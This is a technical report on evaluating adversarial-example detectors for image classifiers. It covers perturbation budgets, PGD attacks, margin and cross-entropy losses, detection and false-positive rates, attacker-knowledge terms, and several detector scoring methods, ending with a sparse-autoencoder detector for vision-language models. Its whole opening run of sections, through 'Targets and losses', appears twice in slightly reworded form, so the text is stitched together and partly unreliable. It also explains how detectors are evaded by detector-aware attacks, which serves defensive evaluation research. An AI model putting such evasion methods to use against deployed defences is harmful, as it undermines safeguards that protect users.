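# Measuring adversarial-example detectors: detection rate, false-positive rate and accuracy under the strongest known attack

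## Adversarial examples, detectors and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, a neural network labels a photograph "cat", an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts a person would not notice, and the network labels the new image "ship". Related attacks on spam filters go back to 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently discovered that following a model's gradients is an effective way to produce adversarial examples, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

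Many defences try to make the classifier label adversarial examples correctly. Others leave the classifier as it is and add a detector, which looks for signs of tampering and rejects inputs that show them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write that researchers turned to detection because most attempts at correct classification had failed. They evaded all ten detectors they examined. Two of the ten had caught about 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored the detector, but none or almost none when the attacker targeted it. Both figures are correct, but they measure detection under different attacks, and most of the trouble with published detection rates comes from confusing the two.

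### How far a pixel may move

Carlini and Wagner start from a natural input $x$ that the classifier labels $l$. An input $x'$ is an adversarial example if it is close to $x$ and the classifier gives it a label other than $l$. Closeness is usually measured by a norm of the difference $x' - x$. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

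The perturbation budget, written ε, caps one of these norms. For small colour images, the usual setting is ε = 8/255 in L∞. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, and *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) still uses it for a new detector. Each colour channel of each pixel is stored as an integer from 0 to 255, and most code rescales these integers to the range 0 to 1, so 8/255 (about 0.031) means eight levels. An attacker can change a red value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108, and can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to eight levels at once.

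A budget in one norm has no fixed equivalent in another. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image moves by the full 8/255, the L2 distance is about 1.74. In a 224×224 colour image, the same L∞ budget allows an L2 distance of about 12.2. A value such as ε = 0.5 therefore doesn't define a budget unless the norm and pixel scale are also given. On the 0-to-1 scale, an L∞ limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image uniformly gray, and Mądry and colleagues used a limit just above 0.5 to cast doubt on an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

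An evaluator can also get the scale wrong by applying the budget to normalised values. Most classifiers subtract a mean from each channel and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 on the normalised values allows a change of only 2/255 in the real image, a quarter of the stated budget. The detector then faces a much weaker attack than the paper reports. Vashagh and Razavi-Far avoid this by using each dataset's statistics to convert both the budget and the step size.

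### Projected Gradient Descent, step by step

Finding a damaging image inside the budget is an optimisation problem, and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) is the standard tool for it. The attacker picks a loss $L$, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse, and computes its gradient with respect to the input. At each pixel the sign of that gradient gives the direction that raises the loss. For an L∞ budget the attack is as follows, close to the notation of *Torchattacks* (2020), the description of a library of attack code:

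$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad u \sim \mathcal{U}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[x-\varepsilon,\; x+\varepsilon]}\bigl(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y))\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the true label, $\alpha$ is the step size and $u$ is a random offset that the attacker draws separately for every value. The clipping, called the "projection", moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed one. A further clip keeps every value between 0 and 255 (or 0 and 1) so that the result remains a valid image.

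If a pixel has the value 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, its allowed interval is 92 to 108. With a random offset of +6.5, the attack starts at 106.5.

In the first step, the gradient at this pixel is +0.003. Only the gradient's sign matters, so the value rises by the full 2 to 108.5, and clipping brings it back to 108. By the second step, the other pixels have changed too, and the gradient at this pixel is −0.4. The value drops by 2 to 106, which is inside the interval, so clipping doesn't change it. A pixel whose original value is 3 would have the interval −5 to 11, trimmed to 0 to 11 because valid pixel values can't be negative.

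The word "descent" confuses people because the attack increases the loss, which is equivalent to descending on the negative of the loss. For an L2 budget, the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation back to the allowed distance. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) write both cases as one rule, in which the attacker steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest among those of unit length in the chosen norm.

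An attack's settings matter as much as its formula. With a random start, a pixel may begin at one edge of the interval and need to reach the other, a distance of 2ε. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) sets the step size to 2ε/40 over 40 steps so that a pixel can cover this distance. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model against 7 steps of size 2, which add up to 14 where 2ε is 16, so a pixel that starts at −8 can get no further than +6. The same model kept 56.1% accuracy against the single-step Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), 50.0% against the 7-step attack and 45.8% against 20 steps of the same size. Restarts, meaning repeated runs from fresh random points, have a similar effect. On handwritten digits, one model's accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

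Researchers also use the name "PGD" for different algorithms. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019, often cited as Hu et al.), Yu, Hu and colleagues use it for an attack that clips to the budget after each step but takes its steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, instead of the sign of the gradient. They note that other authors use the name for the signed version. The details can also differ within one paper. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give a formula that starts from the clean image, but their settings for detector training specify a random start. Anyone who reruns a published evaluation should work from the settings or, better, the code.

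### Targets and losses

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose in advance. If the chosen label is "ship", getting the model to label a cat as a dog is a failure. Targeted attacks are harder. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review of detectors by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), reports that they need larger perturbations and succeed less often. Tramèr and colleagues explain that people who propose attacks tend to run targeted ones, because an attacker who can force a chosen label can also force some wrong label. People who propose defences tend to run untargeted attacks, because a model that withstands those also withstands targeted ones, so a defence paper that reports only targeted attacks has used the easier test.

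The loss expresses the goal as a function with a gradient. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit and written $Z_i$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

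## Adversarial examples, detectors and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the usual example, a neural network labels a photograph "cat", an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts that a person would not notice, and the network then labels it "ship". Two groups independently discovered in 2013 that following a model's gradients is an effective way to produce such inputs, and related attacks on spam filters go back to 2004, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

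Many defences try to make the classifier label altered inputs correctly. Others leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that looks for signs of tampering and rejects inputs that show them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) say that researchers turned to detection because most attempts at correct classification had failed. They tested ten detectors and found a way to evade each one. Two of the ten caught about 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored the detector. When the attacker targeted the detector as well, every attack evaded it, with roughly 10% more distortion. Both measurements are sound, but a reader who sees only "98% detected" cannot tell whether the attacker was trying to evade the detector.

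### How far a pixel may move

Carlini and Wagner start from a natural input $x$ that the classifier labels $l$. An input $x'$ is an adversarial example if it is close to $x$ and the classifier gives it a different label. Closeness is usually measured by a norm of the difference $x' - x$. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

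The perturbation budget, ε, caps one of these norms. A common setting for small colour images is ε = 8/255 in L∞. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, still use it for a new detector. The denominator is 255 because each colour channel of each pixel is stored as an integer from 0 to 255, which most code rescales to the range 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) therefore allows a change of up to eight levels, so a red value of 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. All 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may change by that much at once.

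How a budget in one norm converts to another depends on the size of the image. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, changing every value by the full amount gives an L2 distance of about 1.74 in a CIFAR-10 image and about 12.2 in a 224×224 colour image. A figure such as ε = 0.5 defines a budget only if the norm and pixel scale are also given. Even a fully specified budget can be too large to be sensible. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any picture into a uniform gray square, which makes an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 hard to believe.

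Normalisation can also lead an evaluator to set the wrong attack budget. Many classifiers subtract a mean from each channel and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If that standard deviation is 0.25, applying 8/255 to the normalised values allows a change of only two levels in the real image, a quarter of the stated budget. The detector then faces a much weaker attack than the paper reports. Vashagh and Razavi-Far avoid this by converting both the budget and the step size using each dataset's statistics.

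### Projected Gradient Descent on one pixel

Finding a damaging image inside the budget is an optimisation problem, and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) is the standard tool for it. The attacker picks a loss $L$, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse, and computes its gradient with respect to the input. At each pixel, the sign of that gradient gives the direction that raises the loss. For an L∞ budget the attack runs as follows, close to the notation of *Torchattacks* (2020), the description of a library of attack code:

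$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad u \sim \mathcal{U}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[x-\varepsilon,\; x+\varepsilon]}\bigl(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y))\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the true label, $\alpha$ the step size and $u$ a random offset that the attacker draws separately for every value. The clipping, called the "projection", moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed one. Another clip keeps every value between 0 and 255 (or 0 and 1) so that the result remains a valid image.

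Suppose a pixel has the value 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The allowed interval runs from 92 to 108. If the random offset is +6.5, the attack starts at 106.5.

In the first step, the gradient at this pixel is +0.003. Only its sign matters, so the value rises by the full 2, to 108.5, and clipping brings it back to 108. By the second step, the other pixels have changed too, and the gradient at this pixel is now −0.4. The value drops by 2, to 106, which is inside the interval, so clipping doesn't change it. A pixel with an original value of 3 would have the interval −5 to 11, cut to 0 to 11 because pixel values can't be negative.

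The word "descent" confuses people because the attack increases the loss, which is equivalent to descending on its negative. For an L2 budget, the attacker replaces the gradient's sign with the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shrinks the perturbation back to the allowed distance. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write both cases as one rule: among all directions of at most unit length in the chosen norm, step in the one that raises the loss fastest.

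An attack's settings matter as much as its formula. With a random start, a pixel may begin at one edge of the interval and need to reach the other, a distance of 2ε. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) therefore sets the step size to 2ε/40 over 40 steps. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model against 7 steps of size 2, which add up to 14 where 2ε is 16, so a pixel that starts at −8 can get no further than +6. The model kept 50.0% accuracy against that attack, 45.8% against 20 steps of the same size, and 56.1% against the single-step Fast Gradient Sign Method. Combining longer runs with restarts, meaning repeated runs from fresh random points, also lowers accuracy. On handwritten digits, the same model's accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

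"PGD" also doesn't mean the same algorithm to everyone. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019, often cited as Hu et al. because the first two authors contributed equally) use the name for an attack that takes steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and clips to the budget after each step. They note that some authors use the name for the signed version. Descriptions can differ even within one paper. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give a formula that starts from the clean image, but their settings for detector training specify a random start. Anyone who reruns a published evaluation should work from the settings or, better, the code.

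### Targets and losses

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose in advance. If the attacker wants a picture of a cat to be labelled a ship, for example, the label "dog" counts as a failure. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of detectors, reports that targeted attacks need larger perturbations and succeed less often. Tramèr and colleagues explain that people who propose attacks tend to run targeted ones because an attacker who can force a chosen label can also force some wrong label. Defence papers tend to use untargeted attacks because a model that withstands those also withstands targeted ones, so reporting only targeted attacks makes the test easier for the defence.

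The loss expresses the attacker's goal as a function with a gradient. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, the logits $Z_i$, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one. If a picture of a cat produces the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ship, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%.

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability of one label. An untargeted attacker tries to raise it for the true label, "cat", where it is 0.14. An attacker who wants the model to output "ship" tries to lower the cross-entropy for that label, which is 4.14, by replacing the true label with the target in the loss and stepping against the gradient. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) uses PGD in this targeted form.

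The margin loss skips the probabilities and compares logits directly. In the form that Carlini and Wagner use, with target label $t$, the attacker minimises

$$\ell(x') = \max\bigl(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\bigr).$$

Among the classes other than "ship" in the example, "cat" has the highest logit, so the loss is 5 − 1 = 4. It reaches zero when the logit for "ship" equals the highest other logit. With κ = 0 the loss falls no further, so the attack produces a low-confidence adversarial example, just across the decision boundary. With κ = 5 the loss keeps falling until the logit for "ship" is five above any other. Carlini and Wagner prefer logits because probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single weight can balance a loss based on probabilities against a second term, which matters when that term is a detector.

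### A score, a threshold and four outcomes

A feature-based detector computes a score from features of the input, the network's activations or its outputs, and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. Every input is either clean or adversarial, and the detector either rejects or accepts it. To put numbers in the cells, take a case from Carlini and Wagner. They tried two detectors, each of which trains a network to recognise adversarial examples, on CIFAR-10 (a dataset for which the detectors' designers had made no claims) and found that catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean images. With 1,000 inputs of each kind:

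| | Detector rejects | Detector accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Successful adversarial example | 700 (true positives) | 300 (false negatives) |
| Clean input | 400 (false positives) | 600 (true negatives) |

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, comes from the top row: 700 / (700 + 300) = 70%. The false-positive rate (FPR) comes from the bottom row: 400 / (400 + 600) = 40%. Each rate uses only one row, so neither depends on the ratio of adversarial to clean inputs in the test set. Raising the detector's threshold lowers both rates. A threshold together with its two rates is called an operating point. A detection rate is incomplete without its FPR, because a detector that rejects every input has a detection rate of 100%.

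The word "successful" in the top row matters because PGD sometimes fails, returning an image that the classifier still labels correctly. Such an image is perturbed but is not an adversarial example, and rejecting it prevents no error. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train their detector to label whatever PGD returns as adversarial. That is reasonable for training, but in a test the evaluator has to decide how to count failed attacks and report that choice. Yu and colleagues largely avoid the problem by tuning their attack until it fools the classifier close to 100% of the time.

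Detection rates also depend on the attack. Feature Squeezing is a detector that compares the classifier's output before and after smoothing or coarsening the image. Yu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs with an L∞ budget of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 10%. It detected 67.2% of adversarial examples made with the cross-entropy loss and 2.0% of those made with the margin loss. The attacker did not know about the detector in either case.

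Some papers reverse the table by treating clean inputs as the positive class. Vashagh and Razavi-Far follow the definitions above and label adversarial inputs 1. But Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are $L_2$ adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, mark benign inputs with a plus and adversarial ones with a minus, and one of the two detectors in the CIFAR-10 example assigns 1 to natural images and 0 to adversarial ones. If clean is the positive class, the "true-positive rate" is the share of clean inputs that the detector accepts, and the "false-positive rate" is the share of attacks that it misses. The detector in the table would then have a true-positive rate of 60% and an FPR of 30%, even though its decisions would be the same. A figure "at 5% FPR" would mean that the detector misses 5% of attacks, and would not specify how many clean images it rejects. The area under the curve of true-positive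 against false-positive rates (AUC), which Li, Wang and Wu report, is the same under either convention because it is the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one.

### Three attackers and too many names

When the classifier and detector are separate models, Carlini and Wagner give the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and vary what the attacker knows about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and how it was trained, but not its parameters or the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about both models and tries to evade them together.

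Yu and colleagues call the first of these a gray-box attacker, meaning one who has full access to the classifier but does not know the defence. Guo, Rana and colleagues used the term this way two years earlier in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), and Li, Wang and Wu also use it this way. So does *DAFAR* (2021), a detector paper that uses "white-box", "adaptive" and "defence-aware" interchangeably for an attacker who knows both the classifier and the defence. From here on, this report uses "gray-box" in the same sense and "detector-aware" for an attacker with perfect knowledge.

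Aldahdooh and colleagues keep the two parts separate and give each its own vocabulary, so the same attacker changes colour:

| What the attacker knows of the detector, with the classifier fully known | Carlini and Wagner | Yu and colleagues | Aldahdooh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | zero-knowledge | gray-box | white-box, zero-knowledge |
| Its type, but not its parameters | limited-knowledge | no separate name | white-box, limited-knowledge |
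| Everything | perfect-knowledge | white-box | white-box, perfect-knowledge |

The top row is the most likely to mislead readers, because "robust to white-box PGD" may mean that the attacker had the classifier's gradients but did not know about the detector.

Aldahdooh and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who has the classifier's training data but not its architecture, and who must build a substitute model to attack. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks*, note that the term has more than one definition. They adopt the one from Guo, Rana and colleagues and cite two others. In Taran and colleagues' definition, the attacker knows the architecture and the data but neither the parameters nor the defence. In Zheng and Hong's, the attacker knows the architecture and the defence strategy but not the parameters of either. Definitions still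 differed in 2025. In the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, the gray-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture without its parameters. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, the attacker lacks the model's prior and its training data.

NIST's taxonomy does not clearly classify an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box attacks as those with full knowledge of the system, including adaptive attacks, where the attacker knows the mitigations. In black-box attacks, the attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box covers the range in between. Their gray-box examples include an attacker with the architecture but not the parameters, and one with the model and its parameters but not the training data. An attacker who has the whole classifier but does not know about the detector fits within that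 range but is not among the examples, and the glossary has no entry for "gray-box". Even if it cites NIST, an evaluation therefore has to state what the attacker knows about the classifier (architecture, parameters, training data) and the detector (existence, type, parameters).

In the tests by Yu and colleagues, Feature Squeezing's detection rate fell from 67.2% against the gray-box attacker to 0.2% against one who targeted the detector. The budget, the FPR and the cross-entropy loss were the same as before.

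*DAFAR* defends the gray-box setting as the realistic one because confidentiality and product packaging make it hard for an outsider to learn everything about a model and its defences. That may well be true of many deployments, but a gray-box detection rate depends on those details staying secret, and secrecy may protect the detector less than it seems to. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker trains a substitute detector on similar data and attacks that, relying on the tendency of adversarial examples to fool models other than the one they were made for. Vassilev and colleagues make the case for white-box analysis, which tests a system against the worst adversary it could meet.

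Carlini and Wagner order the tests to save effort. The gray-box attack comes first, because a detector that fails it will fail the others. The detector-aware attack comes second. The limited-knowledge attack is worth running only on a detector that withstood the gray-box attack but failed against the detector-aware one, because the outcome depends on what the attacker learned only in that case.

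## How feature-based detectors score an input

A feature-based detector reduces each input to a score, and its measured performance depends on how it computes that score. Most scoring methods derive from a few designs introduced between 2017 and 2019. Some measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Others alter the image or the network and measure how much the output changes, and still others train a model on examples of attacks. Depending on the method, the detector flags inputs that score above a threshold or below it.

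### Distance from the training data

Natural images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible images, often called the data manifold. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume that a perturbation with no visual meaning pushes an image off this manifold. They look for the displacement in the activations of the network's last hidden layer, written $\phi(x)$, where the classes have a simpler shape than they do in pixel space. If the network assigns $x$ to class $t$, its kernel density score is

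$$\hat{K}(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\bigl(-\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2 / \sigma^2\bigr),$$

where $X_t$ contains the training images of that class. A training image adds almost 1 to the sum if its activations nearly match those of $x$, and almost nothing if they are far away. A low total is suspicious.

The detector has to store activations for the whole training set and compare each new image with every training image in its class, which takes 5,000 comparisons per image on CIFAR-10. The bandwidth σ, which determines what counts as far away, also needs tuning for each dataset. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) tuned σ to 3.79 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 0.26 for CIFAR-10 in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*.

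Ma and colleagues also point out that two points can have the same density and still lie in very different surroundings. Their alternative, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a plane it quadruples it, and in a space of $m$ dimensions it multiplies it by $2^m$. With $r_i$ as the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from $k$ neighbours is

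$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimate of 1.4. Neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give an estimate of 7.1, because nearly equal distances are typical of a high-dimensional space. The assumption is that clean images lie on a surface of few dimensions, while an attacker who may change every pixel moves the image off that surface in directions that natural images don't use. In an illustration by Ma and colleagues, a normal point and an adversarial one both have a density of 0.92, but their LID estimates are 1.53 and 4.36.

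To save time, the detector looks for neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean images, which makes the estimate noisier. It does this at each layer (26 in the CIFAR-10 network) and combines the estimates by logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each. Fitting those weights requires adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 the detector reached an AUC of 98.9% against Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack and 82.4% against the single-step Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM). Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested it on adversarial examples of varying confidence and on examples made for a different network. They found LID ineffective on those made for a different network, so the extra dimensions may depend on which network the attacker used.

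Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise each class by its mean instead of storing the training images. For features $f(x)$, class means $\hat{\mu}_c$ and a covariance matrix $\hat{\Sigma}$ that all classes share, the score is

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\bigl(f(x) - \hat{\mu}_c\bigr)^{\top} \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} \bigl(f(x) - \hat{\mu}_c\bigr).$$

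The Mahalanobis score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input's features to the nearest class mean. This distance counts a deviation as large only if the training data rarely deviate that way. A strongly negative score is suspicious. Lee and colleagues assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. They motivate this assumption by noting that such features lead to a classifier of exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier can have features of any shape, so its form doesn't show that the features are Gaussian. Their experiments provide better evidence, since assigning images to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax layer.

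### A Mahalanobis score by hand

Suppose the last hidden layer has only two units and the training set has four cats and four dogs. The cats' features are (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with mean (0, 0). The dogs' features have the same pattern around a mean of (10, 10). Each image deviates from its class mean by some vector $d$, and averaging $dd^{\top}$ over all eight images gives the shared covariance:

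$$\hat{\Sigma} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.625 & -0.375 \\ -0.375 & 0.625 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two new images arrive, A at (3, 3) and B at (3, −3). Both are 4.24 from the cat mean in ordinary distance. The squared Mahalanobis distance for A is

$$0.625 \cdot 3^2 + 0.625 \cdot 3^2 - 2 \cdot 0.375 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 = 11.25 - 6.75 = 4.5.$$

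For B the last term changes sign, giving 11.25 + 6.75 = 18. The dog mean is farther from both images (24.5 and 68), so the scores are −4.5 for A and −18 for B. Training cats vary a lot along the diagonal on which A lies and little across it, so B is more unusual than A. If the features were Gaussian, about 5% of clean images would score below −6. A detector with that threshold would accept A and reject B.

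If an attack moves the features of a cat image to (11, 10), the nearest mean is that of the dogs, the squared distance is 0.625, and the score is about −0.6. About 73% of clean dog images would lie farther from the mean, so the detector accepts the image. The score measures whether the features are typical of some class, and these features are typical of dogs.

The full detector has more chances to detect such an image because it computes a score $M_\ell$ at several layers and takes a weighted sum, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$. Before scoring each layer, it also changes the image slightly to raise the score, which requires a gradient computation and another pass through the network. It stores only a set of means and one matrix per layer. But Lee and colleagues fit the weights $\alpha_\ell$ on clean and adversarial examples, so the detector still depends on some attack. With a ResNet on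 CIFAR-10, its AUC against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, was 91.6% when the weights were fit using DeepFool examples and 78.1% when they were fit using FGSM examples.

The same paper's introduction reports an improvement over LID from 82.9% to 95.8% in detection rate at 5% FPR. The results table lists 82.2% and 95.8% as AUC values for the same comparison, which suggests that the introduction mislabels AUC values as detection rates.

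### Disturbing the network or the image

Kernel density has trouble with an adversarial example that lies close to the wrong class, as the cat among the dogs does. Feinman and colleagues therefore pair it with a measure of the network's uncertainty. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of a network's units at each step. They leave it on at test time, run each image through $T = 50$ randomly thinned networks and measure how much the output vectors $\hat{y}_i$ disagree:

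$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i^{\top}\hat{y}_i - \Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i\Bigr)^{\top}\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i\Bigr).$$

The score is the sum of the variances of each class's probability across 50 passes, each through a thinned copy of the network. If half the passes give "ship" a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, that class adds 0.04 to the score. If all 50 agree, it adds nothing. A high score is suspicious, on the assumption that the thinned networks agree about natural images and disagree about tampered ones.

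The uncertainty estimate requires 50 passes per image and a network that uses dropout. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, considers the dropout requirement a drastic limitation because newer networks tend to use batch normalisation instead. A logistic regression on density and uncertainty reached an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. Feinman and colleagues counted both clean images and images with random noise as negatives. This is a harder test than using clean images alone, because a detector that reacts to any disturbance would fail it, but it also means that their false positives include noisy images.

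Feature Squeezing disturbs the image instead of the network. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, take the largest change that any one smoothing or coarsening step makes to the output probabilities $g(x)$:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \max_j \; \bigl\|g(x) - g(\mathrm{squeeze}_j(x))\bigr\|_1.$$

The score runs from 0 to 2. If the network gives an image probabilities of 0.90 for ship, 0.08 for cat and 0.02 for dog, and squeezing changes these to 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, the score is 0.75 + 0.72 + 0.03 = 1.50. The CIFAR-10 detector would reject this image because the score exceeds its threshold of 1.14. The detector uses three squeezers, one that cuts the colour depth from 8 bits to 5, another that replaces each pixel with the median of a 2×2 window, and a third that averages similar patches.

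Setting up this detector takes only clean images and no training, but the network must process each input once in its original form and once for each squeezer. The method assumes that squeezing removes the perturbation and hardly changes the network's output on clean images. The second assumption fails if the squeezer is too crude. When Xu and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 images to one bit per colour channel, the network's output on clean images changed almost completely too. They had to raise the threshold to 1.9997 out of 2 to keep false positives below 5%, and the detector caught 1.3% of attacks.

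Random noise can take the place of squeezing. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add noise η to an image that the network labels $y$ and watch how the logit of every other class $z$ moves relative to that of $y$:

$$g_{y,z}(x, \eta) = \bigl[Z_z(x+\eta) - Z_y(x+\eta)\bigr] - \bigl[Z_z(x) - Z_y(x)\bigr].$$

The detector subtracts the mean of this quantity on clean images of class $y$, divides by its standard deviation and averages over many noisy copies. It rejects the image if this average for any class $z$ reaches a threshold $\tau_{y,z}$.

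Suppose an attack makes a classifier label an image of a cat as "ship", with logits of 9 for ship and 6 for cat. Adding noise changes these to 7.5 and 6.5 on average, so the cat logit minus the ship logit rises from −3 to −1, a shift of +2. If the same difference shifts by 0.2 on average for real ships, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised shift is (2 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 3.6. The noise partly undoes the attack by raising the true class relative to the predicted one, so Roth and colleagues can often restore the original label as well.

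The test assumes that the attacker's perturbation is fragile. Roth and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in a narrow cone surrounded by the natural class, so a random step tends to lead back towards that class. Scoring each image requires a batch of forward passes, and each ordered pair of classes needs its own mean, standard deviation and threshold. There are 90 such pairs for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand. On CIFAR-10, the test detected 99.1% of PGD examples with an FPR of 0.2%. Roth and colleagues call this attack white-box, but it is gray-box by the definitions in this report.

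### Training on examples of attacks

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, don't specify what a tampered image looks like and let a network find out. They freeze a trained classifier, make an adversarial copy of every training image and attach a small subnetwork $D$ to one of the middle layers. Its output $p(x) = D(a_\ell(x))$, where $a_\ell(x)$ are the activations of that layer, is the estimated probability that the input is adversarial. Training minimises the cross-entropy

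$$-\sum_i \Bigl[\log\bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr) + \log p(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}})\Bigr].$$

Most of the computation happens before deployment, in generating the attacks and training on twice the original data. Scoring an image only requires running the small subnetwork in addition to the classifier's usual forward pass. The method depends on perturbations being regular enough to learn and on future attacks resembling those in the training set.

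The second assumption held only in part. On ten classes of ImageNet, a subnetwork trained on FGSM examples was right 61% of the time on a mix of clean images and DeepFool examples, where guessing would give 50%. One trained on DeepFool examples scored 84% on FGSM, but on CIFAR-10, training on DeepFool transferred poorly to the other attacks. A subnetwork can also fail to learn a difference that is there to be learned. One trained on a weak L2 attack never did better than chance at detecting it, but another trained on a stronger version of the attack recognised the weak one with 78% accuracy.

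A recent version of this approach works on vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector that replaces the subnetwork with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from 32,768 features, of which at most 64 may be active at once. SAEgis bases its score on which features are active rather than on the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which hardly differed between clean and attacked images.

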